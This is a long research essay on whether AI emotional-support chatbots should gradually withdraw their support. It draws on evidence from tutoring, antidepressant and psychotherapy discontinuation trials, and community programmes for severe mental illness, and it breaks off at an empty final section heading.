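# Users for whom withdrawing emotional support is harmful

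## What is planned fading, and what does it assume about the user?

Planned fading means deliberately reducing support step by step as the person receiving it becomes able to manage without it. Tutors work this way, and many psychotherapists space out their sessions as a treatment nears its end. Some designers of AI systems for emotional support want to do the same. Their systems would teach users ways to cope with distress, then contact them less often and leave more of the coping to them as their skills grew.

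Most of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which can hold open-ended conversations, and few are medical products. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, describe ChatGPT and the companion app Replika as tools for people without a diagnosed mental illness or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an estimate that over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. A fading plan that suits a stressed student will therefore also reach people with recurrent or severe mental illness, people in or just after a crisis, and older people who live alone and see almost nobody. Reducing support could harm some people in these groups.

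### Scaffolding and fading in tutoring

Planned fading comes from research on how adults help children. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) described a tutor helping children put together a wooden pyramid puzzle. They called the help "scaffolding" because it let a child finish a task they couldn't finish alone.

Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, sorts this help into two groups. In the first, the adult narrows the task and keeps the child's attention on the features that matter. In the second, the adult models a more advanced solution. Both depend on the adult repeatedly judging what the child can currently do alone, giving enough help to get past that point, and watching the result. Once the child can manage, the help stops, and it would seem strange for a parent to go on structuring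 the task.

The word "fading" came later. Pea traces it to a 1989 text by Collins, Brown and Newman, which describes a master craftsman who reduces his part to hints and feedback once the learner has a grasp of the skill. Pea makes fading part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", meaning that the person and the tool together do what the person does not do alone. He does not count this as a failure. Many activities that involve computers would be impossible without the computer, and in those cases, he writes, fading is "simply out of the question". He expects the boundary between scaffolding and distributed intelligence to be contentious. The theory of scaffolding does not settle whether a user who steadies herself every night by talking to a chatbot is a learner whose support has lasted too long or part of an arrangement that works.

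The founding paper also offers little evidence about when to withdraw help. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, calls it a descriptive paper, which teachers later took as the practical form of Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can do with help but not alone. A description of what good tutors do cannot show that taking help away at a given moment leaves the learner better off. The tutors were also helping with a wooden puzzle, which is very different from helping someone in despair.

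Designers of AI tutors face the same gap. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) describe a "fading problem", in which teachers and software both find it hard to tell when and how to withdraw support. They warn that if the help goes on too long, the student may develop "learned helplessness" and stop trying. They propose that the software remove its prompts according to the student's speed and accuracy on past tasks, and that it distinguish finishing one task from lasting mastery. Emotional coping has no comparable measure, because a calm fortnight may mean that the user has learned something, that nothing bad happened, or that the conversations were keeping the user calm.

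### How the idea reached emotional support

Fading was easy to carry over from tutoring to psychotherapy because part of psychotherapy already resembles a course of lessons. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), for example, teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that feed their distress. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) tested Woebot, an early CBT chatbot that followed a decision tree and taught CBT ideas through brief daily chats, short videos and word games. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) now recommend "scaffold then fade" for AI mental health tools, in which the system gives structured support at first and gradually passes responsibility to the user. They compare this to a therapist who holds sessions less often to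 promote independence.

Some users also want planned fading. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young adults in the United States between April and July 2026 and asked them to design a chatbot for emotional difficulties. Participants imagined a tool that would organise role play, feedback and daily habits, then do less as their skills improved. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. Most wanted the chatbot to withdraw gradually, at a pace that suited the person, although one thought it should stop responding when asked the same question repeatedly.

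This is thin evidence for fading in general. Each participant worked on two of four scenarios, and the wish came from those who had picked the one about learning to handle emotions. That scenario already described the chatbot as "intended to help you need it less over time", so the interviewers had in effect supplied the answer. The participants were also the users for whom fading looks most promising. For ethical reasons, Liu and Ishfaq accepted only applicants who showed mild to moderate symptoms on a four-question test of anxiety and depression. Seven of the 17 reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, but nobody scored as severe at the time, and nobody was older than 25.

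The interview participant who wanted the chatbot to fall silent treated a repeated question as a reason for it to withdraw. Another, who had a diagnosis of depression, wanted the chatbot to tell him when he kept returning to similar problems, so that he would notice the pattern. The choice between these opposite responses matters for a person whose illness comes and goes, because the same worry turning up for the fifth time may be the first sign of a new episode.

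### Three assumptions

Anyone who plans to fade support assumes that people can learn the skill and keep it, that their need for help will decline, and that other support will be available when the system provides less.

A woman whose depression returns every few years might learn, during a good spell, to catch her bleakest thoughts and question them. She does it well until the next episode, when she can barely concentrate and can no longer use the skill, though she now needs it.

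A man with bipolar disorder, an illness of recurring depression and abnormally high mood, might use a nightly conversation to keep his sleep regular. He might have known for ten years what he ought to do, yet still need the support as much as ever and have no particular reason to think that will change.

An 84-year-old widower has outlived his friends, and his daughter lives abroad. He copes sensibly with bad days. If the chatbot gradually reduces its contact with him, nobody will take its place.

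A system that measured only skill would classify both men as ready for less support. The third assumption is also the one an AI service is least justified in making. Kelly and colleagues observe that developers often deploy these tools because human clinicians are unavailable, and that the people left with the fewest alternatives include those in rural areas and poor communities.

### Four ways support can work

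Fading also assumes that support works in a particular way. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical care about how to design such tools responsibly. They concluded that designers should state a tool's "active ingredients", the proven mechanism by which it helps, and they compared different tools to an over-the-counter drug, a nutritional supplement, a yoga instructor and a primary care provider. When deciding whether to withdraw support, it helps to sort mechanisms by what benefit remains after the support ends.

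Support can work by *teaching* the user a skill. Someone who has learned to break a frightening task into small steps can keep doing so without the chatbot. Teaching is the only mechanism whose benefit clearly lasts after support is withdrawn, and it lasts only if the user keeps the skill.

Support can also be a *treatment that helps only while it lasts*, like a tablet for high blood pressure. A person may sleep and function better because a conversation settles her every evening. If the conversations stop, her evenings go back to what they were, even though she hasn't failed to learn anything.

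Support that serves as *company* is good in itself. An old man who enjoys talking about football for an hour has already benefited when the hour ends. It makes little sense to ask what the hour trained him to do, and if the talks stop, he loses something he enjoyed.

Finally, there is *watchfulness*, the attention of someone or something that would notice a decline. Its value is easy to miss because it has no visible effect while the user is doing well. She may seem to lose nothing when the check-ins end, but she could later stop eating without anyone asking about it.

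Real support mixes skills that users keep with benefits that end when the support does. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked Woebot's users what had been best about it, twelve named something they had learned, nine named the accountability of daily check-ins, and seven named the bot's empathy or personality. One wrote of hoping to be friends with it forever. Woebot's makers built it to teach, but much of what its users valued would end when it stopped. We can't tell from these comments which part lowered anyone's depression, so it is unsafe to assume that a tool helps through the skills it teaches.

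### Why a trial of starting does not answer the question of stopping

The same trial shows how little we can learn about withdrawal from ordinary evidence. Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students with self-reported symptoms of depression and anxiety to either two weeks of Woebot or an electronic book about depression. At the end, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, and the book group averaged 13.7, a moderate difference. The groups did not differ on anxiety. The students were assessed only twice, two to three weeks apart, so the trial did not measure how they did afterward.

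Two chatbots could each lower users' depression scores by 2.5 points, one by teaching users and the other by keeping them company. A trial that tests only the effect of starting support would find the same result for both. If the chatbots are then withdrawn, users of the first may keep their gains while users of the second get worse again.

A longer follow-up would help only partly. It would compare people who once had the chatbot with people who never did, which would show whether some benefit outlasts the support. But a designer of fading must choose between withdrawing support and continuing it, and the follow-up would not show how the first group would have fared had they kept the chatbot. The people also differ, because a trial of starting support enrols people who feel unwell, whereas the decision to taper concerns people who have already improved. And since the comparison group never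 had a companion to lose, the comparison cannot detect harm from the loss itself.

A discontinuation trial directly tests the effect of stopping a treatment. Researchers recruit people who are doing well on the treatment, randomly assign them to continue or stop, and count how many relapse in each group. Random assignment is essential. Users who choose to leave a service may do so because they feel better or because they have become too ill to make the effort, so comparing them with users who stay can't separate the effect of leaving from the reasons they left.

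The design has limits that matter more for conversation than for medicine. A drug trial can hide the switch with a placebo, but users will notice when a chatbot stops replying, and their disappointment may affect how they rate their mood. Stopping abruptly may also do harm that a slow taper would avoid, so a trial of fading needs a group that tapers as well as a group that continues. The results also apply only to people who had improved and agreed to risk losing the support, and those with the most to lose are likely to refuse.

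### The proposal on AI discontinuation effects

Kelly and colleagues focus entirely on the ending of AI support. They coin the term "Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects" for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when an AI mental health service suddenly ends or gets worse. They attribute these effects to losing what felt like a supportive relationship, and they distinguish this from addiction. They also count an update as an ending if it leaves the chatbot running but changes its personality or responsiveness, which they call "zombie AI".

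They classify endings by whether the developer planned the change and whether users heard of it in time to prepare. A scheduled taper with advance notice meets both conditions. To users, a planned update that nobody announces is as abrupt as a breakdown. Where there is time, they recommend a scaffold-then-fade approach, with consent at the outset, repeated reminders of the end date, a taper that users can adjust to their own readiness, and a summary of skills and plans to take away. This approach draws on professional rules for ending therapy.

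The proposal would also sort users by risk. People with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, substance use or a recent crisis would get a longer taper, earlier referral to human services, and human oversight during the transition. This part of the proposal does not exempt anyone from the eventual end of support.

Later, the article suggests that long-term use may be preferable to even the best-designed plan for stopping. A client might finish formal therapy and keep the AI system, which would no longer teach but could still alert the therapist to signs of relapse. The therapist and client would make that decision, and they would discuss it early in treatment. This is hard to reconcile with fading as a general rule, and it leaves out the many users who have no therapist to decide with or to receive an alert.

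The article is a viewpoint and reports no trial. Kelly and colleagues say that their model still needs validation and that tapering itself has yet to be rigorously tested. The Woebot trial, which they cite, does not support their claim that abruptly stopping the chatbot brought depressive symptoms back in some users. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported no such finding and list the lack of follow-up data among the weaknesses of their study.

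## How often does depression return when successful treatment stops?

Researchers have run dozens of discontinuation trials of antidepressants in people who had recovered from depression, but fewer and smaller trials of this kind for talking therapy. Depression suits these trials because it comes back so often. Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues note in *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (2024) that about half of people who have one episode have another, and that the risk grows with each further episode.

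A person whose symptoms have gone, or almost gone, is in remission. Clinicians call it a relapse if the episode returns soon afterwards, and a recurrence if a new one begins after a longer recovery. Many researchers count the two together.

### Stopping antidepressants

Kato, Hori and colleagues (2020), in *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder*, pooled 40 double-blind trials with 8,890 participants, all of whom had improved on an antidepressant and were then randomly assigned to stay on it or switch to a placebo. Over an average of 42 weeks, 39.7 percent of the people on placebo relapsed, compared with 20.9 percent of those who stayed on the drug. Waiting a few months before stopping made little difference. Among patients who had already continued treatment for more than six months after remission, 37.2 percent relapsed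 on placebo and 20.2 percent on the drug.

*Optimal Length of Continuation Therapy in Depression* (1998) suggests that the gap in relapse rates between people who stop treatment and people who continue may narrow when they stop later. In this trial, the last group to switch from fluoxetine to placebo did so after about 50 weeks of treatment. Over the final 12 weeks of the trial, 16.2 percent of them relapsed, compared with 10.7 percent of those who stayed on the drug, and chance could explain the difference. But the comparison includes only people who were still well after about 50 weeks, and many others do not stay well that long.

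Many people take antidepressants for years, but most of the older trials recruited patients who had taken them for only a few months. Lewis, Marston and colleagues studied long-term users in *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (2021). Their trial, ANTLER, enrolled 478 patients from 150 general practices in England. All of them had either had at least two episodes of depression or taken antidepressants for two years or more, and all felt well enough to consider stopping.

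Half of the patients continued at their usual dose. Most of the others took half their dose daily for a month, then half on alternate days for another month, and then only placebo. Patients on fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly, had a shorter taper. All the capsules looked the same. Within a year, 56 percent of the group that stopped had relapsed, compared with 39 percent of the group that continued.

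If 100 such people stop, 56 of them relapse within a year. About 39 would have relapsed even if all 100 had continued, so stopping accounts for 17 extra relapses, or about one for every six people who stop. Keeping everyone on the drug would prevent those 17 relapses, but 44 people would be taking tablets they could have managed without for at least that year. Even afterwards, a doctor can't tell which of the 56 would have stayed well on the drug, because nobody can observe the same patient both stopping and continuing.

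Gemma Lewis, who led the trial, has emphasised the 44% of patients who stopped their antidepressants and did not relapse. In MDedge's *Relapse risk increased with antidepressant discontinuation*, she said that many patients can stop safely if they taper. It is equally correct to emphasise the 56% who relapsed, and which figure matters more depends on how bad a relapse would be for the person.

The two groups differed most in the early months. At 12 weeks, 44 percent of the patients who had stopped said they felt worse than at their last assessment, compared with 21 percent of those who had continued. On the depression questionnaire that the Woebot trial also used, the group that stopped averaged 6.3 points and the group that continued averaged 4.1. By the end of the year the averages were 4.0 and 3.7. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the scores may have converged because 39 percent of the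 group that stopped had by then gone back to an antidepressant prescribed by their own doctor. Much of the recovery may therefore have depended on patients being able to resume treatment.

Restarting an antidepressant does not always work. *Loss of responsiveness on reinstatement of antidepressants after treatment interruption* lists a study in which 26 percent of 58 people who restarted duloxetine did not respond to it. In a study of fluoxetine, 6 of 55 people did not respond the second time, and another 14 responded but lost the benefit within six months. The interruption may not have caused these failures, since some people relapse without ever missing a dose. Still, it is risky to assume that a withdrawal can always be reversed.

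ANTLER's percentages come from an unusual group. The researchers wrote to more than 23,000 patients, and about 6 percent replied. People who dreaded stopping had good reason not to reply. The trial also defined relapse broadly. Two weeks of low mood or lost enjoyment, with at least one other symptom such as fatigue or poor sleep, could be enough, so some of the 56 relapses per 100 were probably mild.

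### Does learning a skill make it safe to stop?

A defender of planned fading could reply that these patients had stopped a drug without learning anything to replace it. *Discontinuation of antidepressant medication after mindfulness-based cognitive therapy for recurrent depression* (Huijbers, Spinhoven and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial closer to what the designers of fading have in mind. The researchers recruited 249 Dutch adults in remission who were taking antidepressants and had been through at least three episodes of depression, and nearly six on average. They offered everyone mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, an eight-week group course that combines meditation with CBT techniques and helps each person write a plan for preventing relapse. They then asked half the patients, chosen at random, to come off the drug over five weeks, starting near the end of the course.

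Over 15 months, 54 percent of the patients assigned to stop relapsed, against 39 percent of those assigned to continue. The researchers had decided in advance to accept stopping as a reasonable alternative only if they could rule out an increase in relapse of more than 25 percentage points. They narrowly failed to do so, even though that limit was generous. The direct comparison also favoured continuing.

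Only 53 percent of the patients assigned to stop had come off the drug within six months. Those who did not follow the plan had started with more residual symptoms, which remain after a person has improved enough to count as recovered. Among patients who followed the plan, 69 percent relapsed after stopping and 46 percent while continuing. That comparison is less trustworthy because it depends partly on which patients chose to follow the plan. The patients and interviewers also knew who had stopped, which could have influenced what they reported.

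Earlier trials of the same course look more favourable to fading because they compared people who took the course and then stopped the drug with people who stayed on the drug and never took the course. According to Huijbers and colleagues, the first group did at least as well. The results are compatible, because learning the skill may protect people about as well as the drug does, while having both protects them better than having only the skill. So a user's success in learning to cope does not show that they no longer need the rest of the support.

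In December 2025 *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a more encouraging meta-analysis of 76 trials with more than 17,000 adults. According to Pulse, a news service for British doctors, the researchers concluded that people who tapered over more than four weeks with psychological support relapsed no more often than people who stayed on their antidepressant. Slow tapering without that support was not clearly better than stopping abruptly. If that holds, a designer who gets the speed of a taper right has solved only part of the problem, because patients also need support during it.

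Several specialists thought the headline went too far. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar, who has received fees from several drug companies, pointed out that the result for tapering with therapy rests on less than 5 percent of the participants. In those trials, between about a quarter and over half of the people in the tapering groups were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them. Another psychiatrist, Hamish McAllister-Williams, said the largest trial behind the result showed an advantage only over continuing an antidepressant that was not working very well. Pulse reports that the researchers themselves say their findings do not show that psychotherapy alone is adequate.

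As an example of psychological support, *Incidence of Major Depressive Disorder Relapse* describes a 1998 Italian trial of forty people with at least three past episodes. Those who tapered off their medication had ten half-hour sessions of CBT while their dose fell every two weeks, with the last two sessions after they had stopped the drug. They were therefore getting more help from a therapist as they took less medication, which is quite different from having a chatbot that gradually withdraws support with nothing else in place.

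### What remains after talking therapy ends

The best evidence for planned fading comes from cognitive therapy, the part of CBT that works on a person's beliefs and interpretations. Voderholzer and colleagues combined 19 trials, with 1,154 participants, that followed patients for at least a year after treatment ended. People who had finished a course of psychotherapy were about 42 percent less likely to relapse than people who had finished a course of antidepressants, with a plausible range of 11 to 62 percent. In one trial that followed patients for two years, 21 percent relapsed after cognitive therapy and 50 percent after medication.

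The pooled figure makes the evidence look more settled than it is. Most individual trials found no significant difference between psychotherapy and medication, and most reports gave too little detail for Voderholzer and colleagues to judge the risk of bias. Patients could also start other treatment during the follow-up. Relapse after psychotherapy was still common, at 33 to 39 percent in several trials.

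These trials also compared people who had ended therapy with people who had ended medication. They show that the benefits of therapy last longer after treatment ends, but not that ending therapy is harmless, because nobody in the comparison continued it.

In 2001, Jarrett and colleagues reported that people who had responded to cognitive therapy relapsed less often if they continued with widely spaced sessions than if the therapy ended. In 2013, they published a larger trial of patients who had responded but remained at higher risk of relapse. The extra sessions again reduced relapse while they lasted, but the advantage disappeared after they ended.

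Talking therapies also differ in the evidence that their benefits last. *Effectiveness, relapse prevention and mechanisms of change*, a 2011 trial plan, describes the evidence for a lasting effect of cognitive therapy as strong and consistent. It also notes that for interpersonal therapy, which deals with grief, disputes, changes of role and isolation, researchers had until then tested the long-term effect only by continuing treatment. A finding that the benefits of cognitive therapy last after treatment ends cannot justify withdrawing support that works through a relationship.

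### Monthly sessions as maintenance

Maintenance support continues after a person has improved, to keep them well. Frank and colleagues tested it in *Three-Year Outcomes for Maintenance Therapies in Recurrent Depression* (1990) with 128 patients who had recovered on interpersonal therapy and imipramine, an older antidepressant. For three years, each patient received monthly therapy, full-dose imipramine, both, a placebo, or therapy with a placebo.

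Imipramine protected patients strongly against new episodes, and monthly therapy protected them modestly. Patients who had only monthly therapy went an average of 82 weeks before a new episode, and those who had therapy with a placebo went 74, according to MDedge. Frank and colleagues concluded that the sessions lengthened the time between episodes, which is a weaker claim than that they prevented episodes. Still, an extra good year matters a lot to someone whose depression keeps returning.

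The content of the sessions also seemed to matter. *Efficacy of Interpersonal Psychotherapy as a Maintenance Treatment of Recurrent Depression* (Frank, Kupfer and colleagues, 1991) examined how closely therapists and patients kept to the method. When they kept to it closely, half of the patients stayed well for almost two years. However, the study did not assign patients to sessions that followed the method more or less closely, and it is probably easier to keep to the method with a patient who is doing well.

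Researchers in Pittsburgh later studied how often maintenance sessions need to happen. They assigned 99 women who had recovered from recurrent depression with interpersonal therapy alone to weekly, fortnightly or monthly sessions for two years. Of the 74 women who stayed in the trial, 26 percent had a recurrence, and the frequency of sessions made no detectable difference. A separate group of women had also needed an antidepressant to recover, and had then stopped taking it. Half of those who stayed in the trial had a recurrence, regardless of how often they had sessions.

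With only 31 to 35 women at each frequency in the main group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no untreated group, because the researchers thought including one would be unethical. Still, it gives some reason to treat reducing contact and ending it as separate decisions, although "fading" covers both. People might do about as well with monthly contact as with weekly contact, but be harmed when it ends.

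The case for maintenance treatment is a little stronger for chronic depression, which lasts two years or more. Klein and colleagues reported in 2004 that patients who had recovered with a therapy designed for chronic depression had fewer recurrences if they continued monthly sessions for a year than if they only had assessments. Voderholzer and colleagues report that the same kind of therapy showed no advantage over an antidepressant when patients were followed for an average of four and a half years after the therapy ended.

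*Treatment strategy for late‐life depression* (Baba, 2023) reports that depression returns more often in old age. Two trials differ on whether monthly therapy helps prevent this. In a 1999 trial, it helped prevent recurrence in patients aged 60 and over, with an average age of 67, who had recovered with nortriptyline and interpersonal therapy. In a 2006 trial of patients aged 70 and over, medication protected against recurrence but monthly therapy did not. The second group's greater age may explain the difference, but two trials are not enough to establish that.

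Carreira and colleagues reanalyzed the 2006 data in 2008, dividing the patients by their scores on cognitive tests. Those with weaker cognition seemed to stay well for longer if they had monthly therapy instead of brief clinic visits. This was a small comparison within a larger trial, and such findings often fail to hold up. The result runs against the logic of scaffolding, because if therapy worked only by teaching, the people least able to learn and remember should have gained least from continuing it. They may have gained from a therapist who remembered things for them or noticed when something was wrong.

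Baba also remarks that patients who have stopped their medication seem less likely to relapse if they keep seeing their doctor, even at long intervals. Baba offers this as a personal observation and says that no evidence has been reported on it.

### Who is most likely to relapse?

Earlier episodes and residual symptoms are two of the most familiar warning signs of relapse. *Psychological interventions for preventing relapse in individuals with partial remission of depression* pooled the individual records of 705 people from 16 trials, all of whom had improved without recovering fully. Those with more earlier episodes, and those with more symptoms at the start of the trials, were more likely to relapse.

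Baba adds that for older patients, the risk of depression returning also depends on the severity of the last episode, the number of treatments tried before one worked, and the time between episodes. Chronic depression, disability from physical illness and a lack of social support also raise the risk. An expert guideline that Baba cites bases the length of treatment on the number of episodes. After one episode, doctors should consider stopping antidepressants once the patient has been well for a year. After two, the patient should continue taking them for two years, and after three or more, for at least three years or indefinitely.

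Childhood adversity often appears on such lists too. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* (Lam, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) includes it among the risk factors for developing depression. A risk factor for developing depression does not necessarily predict who will relapse when treatment ends, and a service should not assume that it does.

These signs are better at predicting relapse across groups than in individuals. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, a study of 103 patients, 35 percent of those the researchers could analyse relapsed after stopping. The patients who relapsed had been through an average of 2.6 episodes, compared with 2.2 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' residual symptoms had been almost identical. The study was small and most of its patients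 had few symptoms left, so it does not overturn the larger analysis. But it suggests that a symptom score, which many services use to decide whether to reduce care, will miss many patients who later relapse.

Predicting who will relapse is also different from predicting who will be harmed by stopping. Imagine one group in which 60 percent relapse if they continue and 65 percent if they stop, and another in which the figures are 10 and 30 percent. Stopping raises the risk by 20 percentage points in the second group and only 5 in the first, even though the first group relapses more often. A designer deciding who should keep support needs to know this increase, but the usual lists of risk factors only identify who is likely to relapse. The pooled analysis of partial remission tested for characteristics that would predict who gained most from preventive therapy, and found none.

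### How far this carries over to chatbots

The figure of 17 extra relapses per 100 can't be used to estimate how many relapses would follow from gradually withdrawing a chatbot's support, because none of these trials studied chatbots. Antidepressants act on the body, and stopping them can cause withdrawal symptoms, which were more common in the ANTLER patients who stopped. Some of what looked like early relapse may have been withdrawal, which has no obvious equivalent when a conversation ends. Trained therapists could also judge a patient's state and call in a doctor. A chatbot's effect might be much weaker than either treatment, in which case withdrawing it would do less harm. It might also keep some people unwell by giving them a place to go over the same worries, and those people could improve when it stopped.

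One primary-care trial is weak evidence that an attempt to withdraw support, which a chatbot's users would notice, could itself be harmful. In *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, only 6 percent of the group meant to come off their antidepressants did so, about the same as in the control group. Yet 26 percent of that group relapsed, against 13 percent of the controls, and the researchers found no link between the extra relapses and actually stopping. The difference was of borderline statistical significance and may be due to chance, or some patients may have found the plan to stop unsettling.

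The relapse rate among people who stayed on treatment is easier to apply to chatbot users, because it does not depend on what a chatbot does. In ANTLER, it was 39 percent within a year. If a chatbot gradually withdraws its support from 100 users who resemble those patients and all stay on their medication, about 39 of them will become depressed again within the year, even if losing the support does no harm. Many of them will relapse after the chatbot has stopped checking on them.

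## What happens when support for severe mental illness has an end date?

Schizophrenia and similar illnesses, more often than depression, leave people needing help with work, money and company long after the worst symptoms have eased. In 1972 Leonard Stein, Mary Ann Test and Arnold Marx began an experiment with people with such illnesses in Madison, Wisconsin. Their programme kept most of its patients out of hospital for a year, but much of the benefit disappeared after the programme ended. Stein and Test published the main results in 1980.

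### The Madison experiment

The founders called the programme Training in Community Living, and their reasoning resembled the idea of scaffolding. According to *Gold Award* (1974), an early account of the programme, they blamed repeated admissions on poor coping skills and thought hospitals made patients more dependent. *Alternative to the hospital* explains that they also assumed patients would learn these skills best where they needed them. Staff would therefore teach patients at home and at work, do less as the patients improved, and stop after 14 months.

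Eighteen staff worked in two shifts from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day, and one of them stayed on call overnight. They helped patients find somewhere to live, then helped them shop, cook and budget. They also helped patients find jobs or places in sheltered workshops and spoke daily with the patients' supervisors. If a patient missed work, a staff member went to the patient's home to sort out the problem.

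*Gold Award* describes a 30-year-old woman, Miss J, whose parents had brought her to the hospital for what would have been her sixth admission. Instead of admitting her, staff helped her rent a room at the YWCA, took her to dinner that evening and picked her up for breakfast the next morning. Over the following weeks she walked out of work, lost her lodgings and asked to move back in with her parents, but staff kept working with her. Seven months in, she had an ordinary job and needed about two hours of staff time a week, which makes her case a strong example for planned fading.

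The first-year results were also good. In the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Community treatment of the mentally ill*, researchers randomly assigned 130 patients to the programme or to hospital treatment followed by ordinary aftercare. About half had schizophrenia, and the average patient had been in hospital five times before. During the year, 6 percent of the programme's patients needed admission. In the hospital group, 34 of the 58 patients who had started in hospital had to go back at least once. The programme's patients worked an average of 225 days, including days in sheltered workshops, compared with 89 in the hospital group.

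Staff then phased out their support over two months, after which the patients received the same services as everyone else. Dixon (2000) reports in *Assertive Community Treatment* that over the next year they gradually lost all their gains except those in competitive employment. They also came to rely more on welfare, though still less than the hospital group did. The share of the programme's patients who relied on income support fell from 38 percent beforehand to 26 percent at 12 months, then rose to 42 percent at 28 months. In the hospital group, it rose from 41 to 49 to 63 percent.

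The researchers kept no comparison group in the programme beyond 14 months, so this was not a discontinuation trial. Still, Dixon concludes that such a programme should not set an arbitrary time limit. The programme's successor, assertive community treatment, sends a team to people with severe mental illness and officially offers support for as long as they need it.

Critics object that open-ended support makes people dependent on services. Many teams discharge stable patients to make room for new ones. Dixon cites a study by Stein and colleagues that compared stable patients of an assertive team with people attending a clubhouse, a less intensive programme. The two groups were similar in work, social relationships and place in the community. This suggests some stable patients could move to lighter support, although Stein and colleagues called for more rigorous studies. Specialists still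 disagree about whether the support has to be open-ended, according to *Pilot study results from the assertive community treatment transitional intervention program*, and some shorter programmes seem to work.

How much a person loses when intensive support ends also depends on what else is available. Killaspy, Mas-Expósito and colleagues (2014) report in *Ten year outcomes of participants in the REACT study* that assertive community treatment in London showed no clinical advantage over ordinary community mental health teams after 18 or 36 months. A patient who moved from an assertive team to an ordinary one there would presumably have lost little.

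### Trials of longer treatment for early psychosis

A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or having delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). Early intervention services treat people intensively after a first episode, usually for about two years, and they work well during that time. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of ten trials with 2,176 patients, in which these services did better than usual care on every outcome analysed, including symptoms and time in hospital.

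The Danish OPUS trial is the largest of these trials to follow patients for 20 years. It randomly assigned 547 people to standard treatment or to two years with a specialised team that visited them, taught social skills and worked with their families. At two years, the OPUS patients had milder symptoms, less substance abuse and lower doses of antipsychotic medication. Three years after the programme ended, these clinical gains had gone, according to *The effect of five years versus two years of specialised assertive intervention* (Melau, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2011), but OPUS patients were still less likely to live in an institution. *Implementation of Early Intervention Services (OPUS) in Denmark* (Nordentoft, 2023) reports no significant differences after 20 years, although by then the researchers could interview only 30 percent of the original patients.

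The obvious response was to make the programme longer. Researchers in Hong Kong, Montreal and Denmark randomly assigned patients who had already had about two years of early intervention to continue with it or move to less specialised care. These trials are much closer to a test of stopping support, but unlike in the antidepressant trials, many of the patients were still unwell. *Neglecting the care of people with schizophrenia* gives the share in remission at the end of each trial.

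| Trial | Patients | Total length of the extended programme | In remission after the extended programme | In remission after two years of the programme, then other care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 160 | 3 years | 78% | 68% |
| Montreal | 220 | 5 years | 43% | 38% |
| Denmark | 400 | 5 years | 22.3% | 21.6% |

A pooled analysis of the three trials found no clear differences in hallucinations, delusions, mood, general functioning or employment, but the individual trials had different results. In Hong Kong, the extra year improved patients' functioning and eased their depression and negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, according to *Discharge destinations for young people with a first episode of psychosis*. Chang and colleagues, who ran that trial, later found that the advantage did not last after the extra year ended. In Montreal, Malla and colleagues reported in 2017 that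 patients who kept the specialised service spent longer in remission, although the two groups had similar shares of patients in remission at the end.

*Five years of specialised early intervention versus two years* (Albert, Melau and colleagues, 2017) reports the Danish trial, which was the largest and the least encouraging about extending treatment. *When should early intervention start, and for how long should it last?* (Albert, Melau and colleagues, 2018) reports that patients in both groups stayed stable or improved, and that the longer treatment brought no further benefit to their symptoms, functioning or thinking. Those who continued were more engaged with the service, had a better working relationship with its staff and were more satisfied. If support is valuable partly as company, the patients who moved on lost something that did not show up in their symptom scores.

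Patients who left the Danish programme still received care. In the original OPUS trial, standard treatment meant a community mental health service with one member of staff for every 20 to 30 patients, compared with one for every ten in OPUS. Progress in Mind's *Early intervention*, a conference report, suggests that standard care had since improved so much in Denmark and Montreal that the longer programmes could add little. That would explain the Danish result, but the trial did not test this explanation. In Hong Kong, where the extra year did help, the comparison group received step-down care, a less intensive service. Nobody has compared ordinary services in the three places closely enough to say whether weaker care made the extra year more valuable in Hong Kong.

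The Danish patients had also started treatment late, half of them after a year or more of psychosis. *The effect of duration of untreated psychosis and treatment delay* (Albert, Melau and colleagues, 2017) found that patients with a shorter delay tended to respond better, so a longer programme might do more for people who reach it early. A tendency within one part of a trial is weak evidence, though. *Sustained specialized and family treatment in first-episode schizophrenia or related disorders* (de Haan, Linszen and colleagues, 2023) compared five years of specialist treatment with usual care among 198 young people in Amsterdam, and found no significant difference in how many of them relapsed or how soon they first did.

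*Three-year outcome comparison between extended early intervention and standard psychiatric care* (Ho, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study from Hong Kong, compares adults who had three years of early intervention with earlier patients who had only standard care. The comparison can show whether the whole programme helps adults, but it cannot separate the effect of the third year from that of the first two.

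The extension trials therefore give little reason to keep everyone in a specialised programme for five years when a competent community team can take over. None of the trials withdrew care altogether, so they do not show what happens to people who leave with no team. A chatbot that gradually withdraws support may leave a user in that position.

### Critical Time Intervention

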